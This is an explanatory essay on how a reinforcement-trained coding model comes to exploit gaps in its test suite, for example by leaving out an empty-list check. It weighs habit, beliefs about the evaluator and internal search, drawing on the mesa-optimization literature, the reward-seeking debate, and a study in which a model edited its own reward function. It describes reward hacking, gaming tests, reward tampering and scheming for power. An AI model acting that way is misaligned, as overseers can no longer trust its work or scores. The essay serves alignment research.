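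The training program interacts with the evaluator only by submitting a function and receiving a number. It uses the model itself to calculate the direction in which to move the weights. It doesn't need a copy of the tests or an estimate of their mistakes, and it can discard the number after the update. Neither the optimization process nor the model needs a representation of the blind spot.

Suppose two evaluators give the same score to every function the model writes during training. One has no empty-list test because the engineer forgot to write it. The other has the test, but a software fault counts every crash on it as a pass. Training against either one, with the same random choices, produces identical weights. If the model knows why its evaluator accepts functions that crash on empty lists, it must have learned that from something other than the scores.

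The model can also learn from scores that the short version passes, but not that this version should fail. It has to learn what counts as correct from something else, such as the code and documentation it was trained to predict during pretraining.

### How many bits reach the model

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. It carries less when the result is more predictable. If a share p of functions pass, each score carries an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 0.81 bits when 75% pass and 0.08 when 99% pass. So 100,000 scored functions can supply at most 100,000 bits about this evaluator, and at most about 81,000 if 75% pass.

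Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used this kind of accounting to explain why LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, performed as well as training all the weights in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, so at one bit per attempt it received at most 320,000 bits. Even the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model, which matched full training, has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that much information. By the same estimate, the 5.3 million episodes used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied 5.3 million bits.

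Pretraining provides a training signal at every token, while reinforcement learning may provide one number after hundreds of thousands of tokens, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out. Thinking Machines put the difference in signal per token at roughly a thousandfold for episodes thousands of tokens long.

With a limit of 100,000 bits, 100,000 passes and fails could not convey an arbitrary reward model with a billion 16-bit parameters, which takes 16 billion bits to write down. But describing a blind spot can take far fewer bits. If the model can already distinguish 1,000 kinds of unusual input, it takes about ten bits to specify the one that the tests omit. Recording whether the tests cover each kind takes 1,000 bits, or 1% of the limit.

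Pretraining may reduce the requirement further. A model that has read thousands of test suites may already expect a quick suite to skip empty inputs, and a few scores could be enough to confirm it. A bit count can therefore show that a very detailed belief about the evaluator must have come mostly from sources other than the scores, but it can't show that the model has no such belief. These sources include pretraining, the prompt, and files and error messages that the model reads while it works. An error message that names a failing test can reveal far more than a fail mark, so the investigator should list these sources before relying on the bit count.

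A large amount of information in a model does not prove that something inside it represents the evaluator. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of situations and m is the number of actions available in each. For 100 situations with two possible actions each, that comes to 100 bits. But a policy that is just a list of the 100 chosen actions also contains 100 bits.

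### Evaluator errors written into probabilities

A trained policy can contain a precise record of its evaluator's errors in the same way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the relationship from the exponential weighting that gave the table of temperatures earlier. For a prompt x and an output y, the ideal policy under a divergence penalty is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

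Here π₀ is the output's probability before training, π is its probability after training, r is its score and β is the temperature. Z(x) is the sum of the weighted probabilities of all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, because Z(x) sums over every output. So for two outputs to the same prompt, the left-hand sides differ by exactly the difference between their scores.

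At a temperature of 0.2, correct functions fell from 60% to 59.3% of the coding model's outputs, which makes the left side about −0.002. Functions with the empty-list bug rose from 15% to 40.3%, which makes it about 0.198. The two values differ by 0.2, the extra score that the evaluator gives to functions with the bug. Anyone who has both sets of probabilities can therefore calculate the size of the evaluator's mistake.

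The model doesn't have to do this calculation. It needs only its current probabilities to write a function, not the old ones, and the number 0.2 doesn't have to appear anywhere in the network. The whole policy in this example could be a list of three percentages. So the evaluator's errors can shape every probability the policy assigns even if the policy has no separate representation of the evaluator.

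The identity is also too general to be evidence that a model has a belief about its evaluator. Any policy that gives some probability to each output the original model could produce is the ideal policy for the score defined by the left side of the equation. Even a policy that chose between two programs by tossing a coin would have an "implicit reward" in this sense.

An investigator also can't recover everything about the evaluator's scores this way. If the evaluator adds the same bonus to every function written for a particular request, the ideal policy doesn't change, so the policy can't reveal leniency towards a whole request. The match between probabilities and scores is also exact only at the optimum, and real training usually stops short of it. Shang and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training can stall for an arbitrarily long time near mediocre outputs. The probabilities may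 then be a poor guide to the scores.

#### How well the record generalizes

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied how well this record carries over to new text. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models and preference data. One calculated its reward from the probabilities, as in the identity above. The other used a small added layer to score the network's internal representation of an answer. In tests on six language models with up to 8 billion parameters, the reward based on probabilities usually ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than the other kind did. On new subjects, mathematics and code, it did as well or better.

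Razin and colleagues traced the weakness to a reliance on particular tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one answer can leave the reward of a reworded version unchanged, or even lower it. They trained on preferences between pairs of answers, not on test results, but their finding suggests an experiment in which the coding model is asked for the same functions in an unfamiliar coding style, scored by the same tests. A habit tied to familiar phrasing might weaken, while a belief about the tests would still apply.

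In another experiment, Razin and colleagues tested a billion-parameter model on finding Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but the model never generated a valid route. The information an investigator can extract from a policy's probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to what the policy can put into its outputs.

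### A reason that nobody represents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains a trait even though nobody had it in mind. One of his examples is the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that its foster parents will then have more food for it. The chick doesn't understand this, and neither does natural selection, which has no mind. The behavior spread because cuckoos that pushed eggs out left more descendants.

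The coding model's tests never use an empty list, and shorter code scores higher. Those facts explain why leaving out the empty-list check became common, but perhaps nobody has connected them. The engineer forgot about empty lists, the training program handles only numbers, and the policy may contain only a tendency to write short functions. In that case, "The model leaves out the check because the tests don't cover it" is a true account of the model's training but a false one of what guides the model now.

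If a second model is trained against fuller tests and its code includes the check, that confirms that the gap in the original tests caused the bug. It doesn't show that the first model knows about the gap, because fuller tests would also have prevented the model from learning a mere habit of omitting the check.

### One evaluator or several

A habit is enough to produce the exploit when one fixed evaluator scores familiar kinds of request. The highest-scoring code for each request is then always the same, so keeping track of the tests would not raise the policy's score.

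Habits can also spread beyond the outputs that training has scored. Shang and colleagues derived an equation for training in which an output's logit changes with both its own score and the scores of other outputs with similar features. Their analysis covers outputs to a single prompt, but a language model also shares features across prompts. Reinforcing short functions for averaging a list may therefore make short functions for finding the median more common. An exploit that appears in a slightly new task is thus weak evidence that the model has a belief about its evaluator.

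Now suppose the developers use two test suites, and only the second includes empty lists. On the first suite, buggy functions score 1.0 and correct functions 0.8, as before. On the second, buggy functions score 0 and correct functions still score 0.8. The table gives the average scores of three policies that make no other mistakes.

| Share of requests scored by the first suite | Always include the check | Never include it | Include it only for the second suite |
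|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adapting to the suite gains 0.10 over the better fixed policy when the suites are equally common, 0.16 when the first suite grades 80% of requests, and nothing when it grades all of them. Training rewards information about the evaluator only if that information changes which code scores best. The policy also needs some way to tell which suite it faces. Otherwise, its best option is one of the fixed policies in the first two columns.

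Even with two suites, a pair of habits can be enough. If each prompt begins with the name of its suite, the policy can learn to leave out the check after "quick" and include it after "full". Ofria's digital organisms evolved a similar response to their test environment. More suites don't necessarily require anything more sophisticated. Ten optional tests can be combined into 1,024 suites, but ten separate habits can handle them all if each test has its own cue and affects only one line of code.

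Habits fail when the right code depends on a cue that training never connected to it. Suppose that, after training, a prompt describes a third suite: "Each test uses a list of one to ten random positive numbers." To exploit this suite, the model has to infer that it contains no empty lists or negative numbers. If the model drops both checks before receiving any score from the new suite, reinforcement of that particular response can't explain the change. The model must have used the description to anticipate what the tests would accept.

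Establishing this requires a comparison, because the original model already wrote the empty-list bug 15% of the time. An investigator could give the model the same requests with an equally long description of tests that do include empty lists and negative numbers. Both prompts should state that users will supply such inputs, or the model might reasonably take the test description as a guide to what the function is for. If the checks disappear only when the described tests omit those inputs, a belief about the evaluator is influencing the code. The comparison would not show whether the model also runs an internal search.

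### Does good control require a model?

According to an older argument, any successful policy must contain a model, however it was trained. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, meaning anything that acts on a system to control an outcome. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome's entropy, a measure of how much it varies, is as low as possible. In the coding example, the system is the test suite, the regulator is the policy and the outcome is the score.

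Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another while the system is in the same state. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common overall would reduce the variation in outcomes, so this regulator can't be optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of them and drop the others without doing any worse. The simplified regulator follows a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, which Conant and Ashby called a model. They acknowledged that other regulators could be equally successful without being models, but described those as unnecessarily complex.

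This is a very weak sense of "model". A policy that always includes the empty-list check scores a constant 0.8 with either suite. It also assigns one action to each suite, so it satisfies the theorem perfectly even though it ignores which suite it faces. A policy that failed every test would also qualify, because its score wouldn't vary.

Critics have made similar objections to the good regulator theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the rule can assign the same action to every state. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) notes that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks,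 partly because its premises are unlikely to hold in practice.

Wentworth then proved a different theorem, under whose conditions a regulator must store a model. The regulator first sees evidence about the system and summarizes that evidence. Later it learns which of many tasks it faces, and must choose an action using only the summary and the task. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally on every task, that its summary is as small as possible, and that the tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different actions in at least one task. The summary must then be equivalent to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's possible states after seeing the evidence.

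For the coding model, the evidence might be a description of the tests, followed by a request. If every request is for a function that averages a list, the model's summary of the description needs only one bit, to record whether to include the check. If requests may involve dates, file names or sorting, the summary has to keep anything about the tests that could matter to any of them. This supports the idea that varied requests favor an evaluator belief. But trained networks are rarely optimal and may store more than they need. A language model can also reread the description in its prompt when the request arrives, so it may not need to prepare a summary.

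*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the general claim by changing what it means to have a model. It proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. For each internal state of the regulator, the observer lists the environment states that could occur with that internal state while regulation succeeds, and treats that list as the regulator's beliefs.

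The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, in which beliefs change as clues rule out suspects. A coding model with a fixed habit resembles the doorstop. An observer could say it believes that its tests will accept unchecked division, but that belief would be the same whatever the coding model read about the tests. An investigator learns more by measuring whether the attributed belief changes with evidence about the tests.

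### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result for agents that can pursue many different goals. They considered environments with a finite number of states in which the agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent can be given goals with up to n steps, and on each goal its chance of success is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a particular action leads from one state to another. An outsider can then estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

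√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals that both involve trying the same action n times. The agent achieves the first goal if a particular result occurs at most r times, and the second if it occurs more than r times. A capable agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, and its actions reveal which one it chose. As r rises from zero, the agent eventually switches from the second goal to the first, and the switching point shows roughly how often the result occurs. Similarly, an experimenter could ask a coding agent to bet on whether more than r of its next n unchecked functions will pass.

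Suppose n is 101 and δ is 0.1. For a result with a 50% chance, the error is at most about 0.075, so the agent's choices must reflect a fairly accurate estimate. For a result with a 0.1% chance, the error can be up to 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent could treat the result as impossible and still meet the theorem's requirements. Even a very capable coding agent may therefore have no useful model of a blind spot that rarely affects its results.

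Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing useful about its environment's probabilities, because it needs to know which action is best but not how likely each action is to succeed.

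A coding model that submits one function and receives one score is in much the same position with respect to its tests. It may write hundreds of tokens first, but only its own text changes before the score arrives. A policy that has learned which version of a function scores best doesn't need to predict the score, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain a model of the tests.

A coding agent that edits files, runs tests, reads the results and tries again over dozens of steps comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. It comes closer still if it can pursue different goals on request, such as passing one test suite before starting on another. Some tests may be hidden from it, which violates the theorem's assumption that the agent sees the whole state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result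 to agents that see only part of their environment.

Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. As with the implicit reward, an outsider recovers the information from the policy's choices. If a coding agent reliably succeeds at many long tasks that depend on test results, an investigator has good reason to expect that its choices encode how those tests behave. Experiments on the agent itself are needed to find out whether anything inside it represents the tests and shapes the code it writes.

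## Judging how likely training is to build an internal search

The theorems about required models leave open whether a policy uses the information that its choices encode. A coding model could encode a lot about its tests and still write each function without considering alternatives, or it could compare several versions and submit the one with the highest predicted score. Before running experiments, an investigator needs a rough estimate of how often training produces a policy that searches like this, because most experiments on a model give ambiguous results. If 1% of models trained in a certain way search, then a result ten times as likely from a model that searches as from one that doesn't raises the probability of search to only about 9%. Starting from 30%, the same result raises it to about 81%.

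### Optimizers that produce optimizers

This debate uses definitions from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights step by step, fits this definition because it searches through possible weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a learned optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer".

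A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching for a good design. Training can likewise fit the coding model closely to its tests without the model searching for anything. An observer can always work backwards from behavior to an objective, even for a bottle cap, whose objective would just be to behave as it does. Rafailov and colleagues' identity similarly assigns an implicit reward to almost any policy.

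A learned optimizer may pursue an objective other than the training score, as long as pursuing it produced good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and observers can't tell which from its behavior until it enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

The coding model could similarly search for the shortest function that works on every input it considers. If those inputs don't include an empty list, the search leaves the bug in place without the model representing the tests. An investigator who found an internal search would still have to check whether predicted scores guide it.

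### Conditions that favor a learned search

Hubinger and colleagues' main argument is about where optimization happens. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can use its bits to tune ready-made responses or to build a search that computes a response when a situation arises.

Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. Building a search that contributes x bits in each situation costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

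(P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. As an example, the table uses P = 10,000 and f(x) = 10x², so each increase in a search's strength takes more optimization power to build than the last.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation without search | Best value of x | Bits per situation with the best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 102.5 |
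| 400 | 25 | 20 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

A search adds almost nothing when there are only ten situations, but with a thousand, it is best to put all of the training effort into the search, because tuning achieves little when divided among so many situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that N is vague. That matters a good deal for the coding model, whose training may include 100,000 different requests. For the empty-list check, these requests are all one situation, because leaving out the check scores best every time. Varied requests could therefore produce a search over ways to solve programming problems while the exploit remains a habit, because a search over scores becomes useful only when the evaluators vary too.

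Training might also produce a search because a search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general method for finding paths, so training that strongly favors short descriptions might produce a path-finder even from a single maze. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely in systems that have to predict people, since people often search and a system could use the same machinery to make its own choices. Language models learn to predict human text, which includes programmers discussing what a test suite would catch.

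Other conditions make training less likely to build a search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can only reach designs whose intermediate stages also score well, and a partly built search may not improve the score. A penalty on running time favors responses worked out during training. Simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe don't need a search, because a few rules are enough to play perfectly. Developers can also reduce the benefit of a learned search by adding one of their own. If a program will filter sixteen functions through the tests anyway, the policy gains less from comparing them itself.

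### Using a belief without searching

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only systems that compare options. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that powerful systems can steer towards an outcome without comparing options. In selection, such as best-of-n sampling, a process can try any option and get feedback on it, and only the final choice matters. In control, a process takes a single path, and every step affects the result. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control because it can't try several routes and then choose the best.

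Demski's examples range from a bottle cap, which has no sensors, through a thermostat and a plant, to a guided missile and a chess program. The missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, but it probably calculates its course with a formula. The chess program also has to play one game from start to finish, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible moves.

The four explanations for the empty-list bugs fit on this scale. A habit resembles the bottle cap, or the thermostat if a cue in the prompt triggers it. An evaluator belief can work like the missile's model, with information about the tests directly making the policy more or less likely to include the check. Evaluator search resembles the chess program. When a program filters the outputs of an unchanged policy, the selection happens outside the policy. Because an evaluator belief can affect the policy without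 a search, an argument that training rarely builds an internal search does little to rule out such a belief.

Demski also points out that a search inside a controller evaluates options within its own model of the world, so it can do no better than that model allows. So if the coding model wrongly expects its tests to skip negative numbers, it may write functions that break on negative numbers and then fail. A series of failed exploits that matched a mistaken description of the tests would suggest that the model had a belief about the tests, whether or not it compared alternatives. Selection by score would not easily explain these failures, because training discourages functions that fail.

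Demski offers the distinction as a rough grouping without a formal definition, and some systems fit both categories. For example, a language model that drafts three functions in its reasoning is selecting among drafts, but each token it writes also limits what it can do next.

### The computing cost of search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, disputes the argument from compact policies. A program's simplicity is usually measured by the length of its description, which ignores how long it takes to run. Search counts as simple by that measure because "try everything and keep the best" is a very short instruction. Bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, is an extreme example of a method that is short to describe but can take very long to run.

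Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network whose computation and memory are fixed in advance. The essay's example is a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation the network uses to generate and compare candidates is unavailable for producing a better answer directly. The essay concludes that gradient descent is more likely to find "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something else that people have little intuition for.

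This argument is persuasive for the coding model's original exploit, because with one fixed test suite, a habit produces the same code as an internal comparison of versions and takes much less computation.

The essay's conclusion applies to search but not to control, so a network could still represent a desired outcome and steer towards it. Search may also develop in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. According to the essay, human evolution may be a poor guide because the brain's design has to pass through a relatively small genome, which favors compact methods such as search, while gradient descent sets each weight directly. Future training methods could create a similar bottleneck.

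The researcher John Wentworth replied that many useful heuristics are general-purpose, and that search is recursive, since solving a problem involves solving smaller problems within it. Both points suggest that a network could reuse the same search machinery many times, which would make it worth having. Wentworth also defines search more broadly than the essay does, as any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution. People solve hard problems mostly by breaking them down and drawing analogies, and they evaluate few complete solutions. That would count as search under Wentworth's definition but not under the essay's.

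Part of this disagreement is therefore about what the word "search" means. If the coding model reads a description of its tests and concludes in one step that the check is unnecessary, Wentworth might call that reasoning "search", even though the model need not have compared any candidates. In the terms used here, the model's conclusion is an evaluator belief.

Another dispute is about what gradient descent favors. One commenter argued that simple behaviors occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training from a random starting point is likely to reach them. The author answered that gradient descent favors functions that are small by a mathematical measure of size, and that such functions need not have short descriptions. Neither argument shows how often training produces a search.

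The fixed computation budget applies to each token, so a language model can do more computation by writing more tokens. A model with 50 sequential steps per token that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning has 100,000 sequential steps available, and it can use the text as memory. The amount of computation a search needs is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a search hidden inside the network than one carried out in written reasoning.

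### Planning inside game-playing networks

Researchers have found planning inside networks that play games, so the computation that search requires does not always stop training from building it. The clearest case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a "model-free" agent, one whose designers gave it no simulator of the game to plan with. It learned from reward over 250 million moves.

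Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that were given only the board. Over successive rounds of computation, the decoded plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes changed after leading to a dead end. The agent's plans improved when the researchers made it wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

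In levels with a short route and a long one, they then added the probes' directions to the network's activity so that it represented the long route as its plan. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 28% to 34% when they added random directions of similar size. Changing the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

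This is strong evidence that reward alone can produce a planner, but Sokoban has nearly every feature that favors planning. Each level has a new layout, early mistakes can be permanent, and the network runs several rounds of computation before each move. Sokoban closely resembles the random mazes that were an exception to the earlier argument. Bush and colleagues also found planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

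Chess provides less direct evidence than Sokoban about what reward alone can build, because the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, learned to imitate the results of a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) showed that this network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one, but did not test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

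A network can also compute the right answer in an intermediate layer and then output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output did not. The network's look-ahead was still working in these positions. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the later layers usually replaced them with quieter moves. Steering the network away from its preference for safe play recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles.

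A coding model could similarly work out that its tests skip empty lists and write a check for them anyway, because the correct code it learned from always had one. So an investigator who finds a representation of the tests in the model, or even a search that uses it, still has to measure its effect on the code the model writes.

#### From moves to an evaluator's errors

The Sokoban agent predicts where boxes will go using only information on the board. Solving the level and scoring well are the same thing, so the agent doesn't need to represent whatever assigns its score.

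Suppose a faulty scorer counts any box in the top-left corner as being on a target. The agent would probably learn to push boxes there, and the probes might show it planning the route. But the plan would look the same if the network treated the corner as another target. To search over the scorer's errors, the agent would have to predict what the scorer accepts, keep that separate from what solves the level, and look for moves where the two differ.

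This would be harder for the coding model in one respect, because its tests are hidden, but it would have an advantage over the Sokoban agent because it was trained on text about test suites and their usual gaps. Evidence of planning in games therefore makes it more likely that training can build a search, but is only weak evidence about whether the search would use predicted scores.

### Does reward become the goal?

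In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that policy-gradient training usually would not produce a model that seeks reward. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not be about reward. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a can is probably processing information about trash when it earns the reward, so training strengthens its tendencies to recognize, grab and drop trash. The robot might later learn that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. That knowledge would not motivate it to seize the button, because training never strengthened a desire for button presses.

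Turner rejects the common objection that training should produce agents that want high reward because it selects for high reward. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for passing on genes without producing animals whose main goal is to pass them on. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it in training. For the coding model, that includes a passing test, short code and correct results on ordinary lists.

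Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The agent doesn't need to represent reward or run a search, so an agent acting out of habit could qualify. Conversely, a model might search for high-scoring code only to avoid being modified, without valuing reward for its own sake. Turner's claim is about what agents ultimately pursue, so it can't be used to tell which of the four explanations accounts for the empty-list bugs.

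#### A simple algorithm can train a sophisticated one

The main reply to Turner is that a training algorithm with no model of anything can produce a policy that models its situation. Suppose only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input will learn to pull that lever during training, and will keep pulling it if the reward then moves to the other lever. But suppose the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and trains through many such swaps. It can learn to try the old lever a few times after a swap and switch when it gives no reward, without any further change to its weights. The training algorithm still only strengthens whatever scored well, but the policy it has trained now tracks its situation and adapts to get more reward.

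A coding agent that sees its test results could learn something similar. Suppose functions without the empty-list check fail 20% of the time under a quick test suite and 80% of the time under a full one, and the agent initially assigns a 1% probability to facing the full suite. Each failure multiplies the odds of the full suite by four. The probability of the full suite is 39% after three straight failures and 72% after four, so a careful reasoner would start adding the check.

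But a rule that adds the check after four straight failures would produce the same code. Those who make this reply themselves point out that training can compress a compute-heavy calculation into a simple rule like this. Rapid adaptation therefore rules out a fixed response, but not a habit that depends on recent results. The reply also holds only if the agent sees its rewards or can work out some other way which code will earn them. The original coding model submits one function and never sees the score, so it has no earlier results to learn from within a task.

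Both sides appeal to evolution, and both can be right. Evolution produced humans, who can model a game and plan to win it, which supports the claim that a simple process can build a planner. But humans do not value spreading their genes above everything else, which supports Turner's claim that a planner's goal can differ from the criterion used to select it.

#### Turner's restatement

Since then, language models have often cheated on tests, and some people have taken this as evidence against Turner's claim. In December 2025, Turner replied that "reward hacking" has two meanings. Specification gaming is finding an unintended way to complete a task, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. Reward optimization is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function or searching for an input that gets the highest score from the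 model's particular reward model. Turner says that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, and that the 2022 essay was about reward optimization.

The boundary is not always clear. Suppose a coding model is asked to speed up a function and overwrites the timer to read zero. The timer could count as part of the reward function or as something the reward function measures. The empty-list bug is far from this boundary. Leaving out the check is at most specification gaming, but the model could still be leaving it out because of what it knows about the tests, so we can't use Turner's distinction to determine whether the model has a habit or an evaluator belief.

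Turner also withdrew one of his original arguments. In 2022, he reasoned that agents early in training would not know about reward, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it before other motives had formed. But language models have already read about reward and reward-seeking AIs by the time reinforcement learning begins, so such thoughts may be available from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may act out the stereotype of an AI that wants reward. It is also more plausible that a model has beliefs about its evaluator, since pretraining covers test suites too.

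Turner cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as evidence. In that study, researchers trained a Claude model on increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Even several times that many would be well under 1%, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact count. The result suggests that this training rarely led to tampering, but a model could track its tests closely and still leave its reward function alone. It might expect to be caught, or other training might have taught it not to interfere with such files.

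Turner predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and describes what would prove him wrong. Across varied tasks, a trained system would have to choose more reward over completing the task in more than 70% of clear choices between the two. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and do all this without instructions or training examples directing it to maximize reward. Disproving his second prediction would take stronger evidence, showing that the behavior came from reinforcement learning and not from what the model had read about misbehaving AIs. The belief-change experiments at OpenAI would not meet even the first standard, because they measure whether a model follows a grader's preferences, not whether it tries to influence the reward signal.

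Because the conditions are so strict, Turner's predictions could hold even if most coding agents knew exactly what their tests omitted.

### How the variety of training affects the odds

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model offers a more direct way to compare possible motives. It arranges the effects of a model's behavior in a causal chain. For example, code passes tests, passing earns reward, reward strengthens the computations that produced the code, and those computations influence the model's behavior after release, which can have further effects in the world. Training selects for a motive if acting on it causes that motive to gain influence.

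Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that can do equally well. Fitness-seekers want influence on the model's later behavior, or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Schemers want something this influence would make possible, such as long-term power, and seek high scores to get it. Kludges are collections of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behavior. The table shows how each might explain the coding model's bugs.

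| Motive | What it might look like in the coding model | Which explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | It prefers short functions and avoids special cases | Habit, though some narrow drives could involve beliefs about tests |
| Fitness-seeker | It leaves out whatever it expects the evaluator not to reward | Evaluator belief, or evaluator search if it compares versions |
| Schemer | It does the same, in order to keep its influence for a later aim | Evaluator belief or evaluator search, combined with a long-term goal |

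If someone else filters a policy's outputs and the policy itself doesn't change, none of these motives explains the bugs in those outputs. A fitness-seeker also doesn't have to run an internal search. Redwood Research points out that a model can store most of its reasoning about how to score well instead of working it out each time, as long as it generalizes as though it wanted a high score.

Factors other than the score determine which of these families training produces. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies everywhere, which may be simpler to represent than many separate drives, but habits are quicker to run. A schemer also needs an extra step of reasoning, from its distant goal to the current score. If training never exercises this step separately, the model may lose it and become a fitness-seeker. Some people expect scheming because many different long-term goals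 would lead to it, but the number of such goals is weak evidence unless we know which ones networks tend to learn.

The variety of training environments matters most for the coding model. Narrow drives work badly in a new environment because none of them fits it. A model that can work out what will score well does better there, and training strengthens that ability each time it helps. Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts spread equally over 50 environments with different evaluators. Training then has 2,000 chances to strengthen a drive that suits only one environment, and 100,000 chances to strengthen a general tendency to work out what the evaluator rewards. If developers use only a few kinds of evaluator, however, one drive for each may be enough.

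Real training also stops well short of the highest-scoring behavior. Many models finish reinforcement learning without using exploits that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them. The habits they learned in pretraining still strongly influence their behavior.

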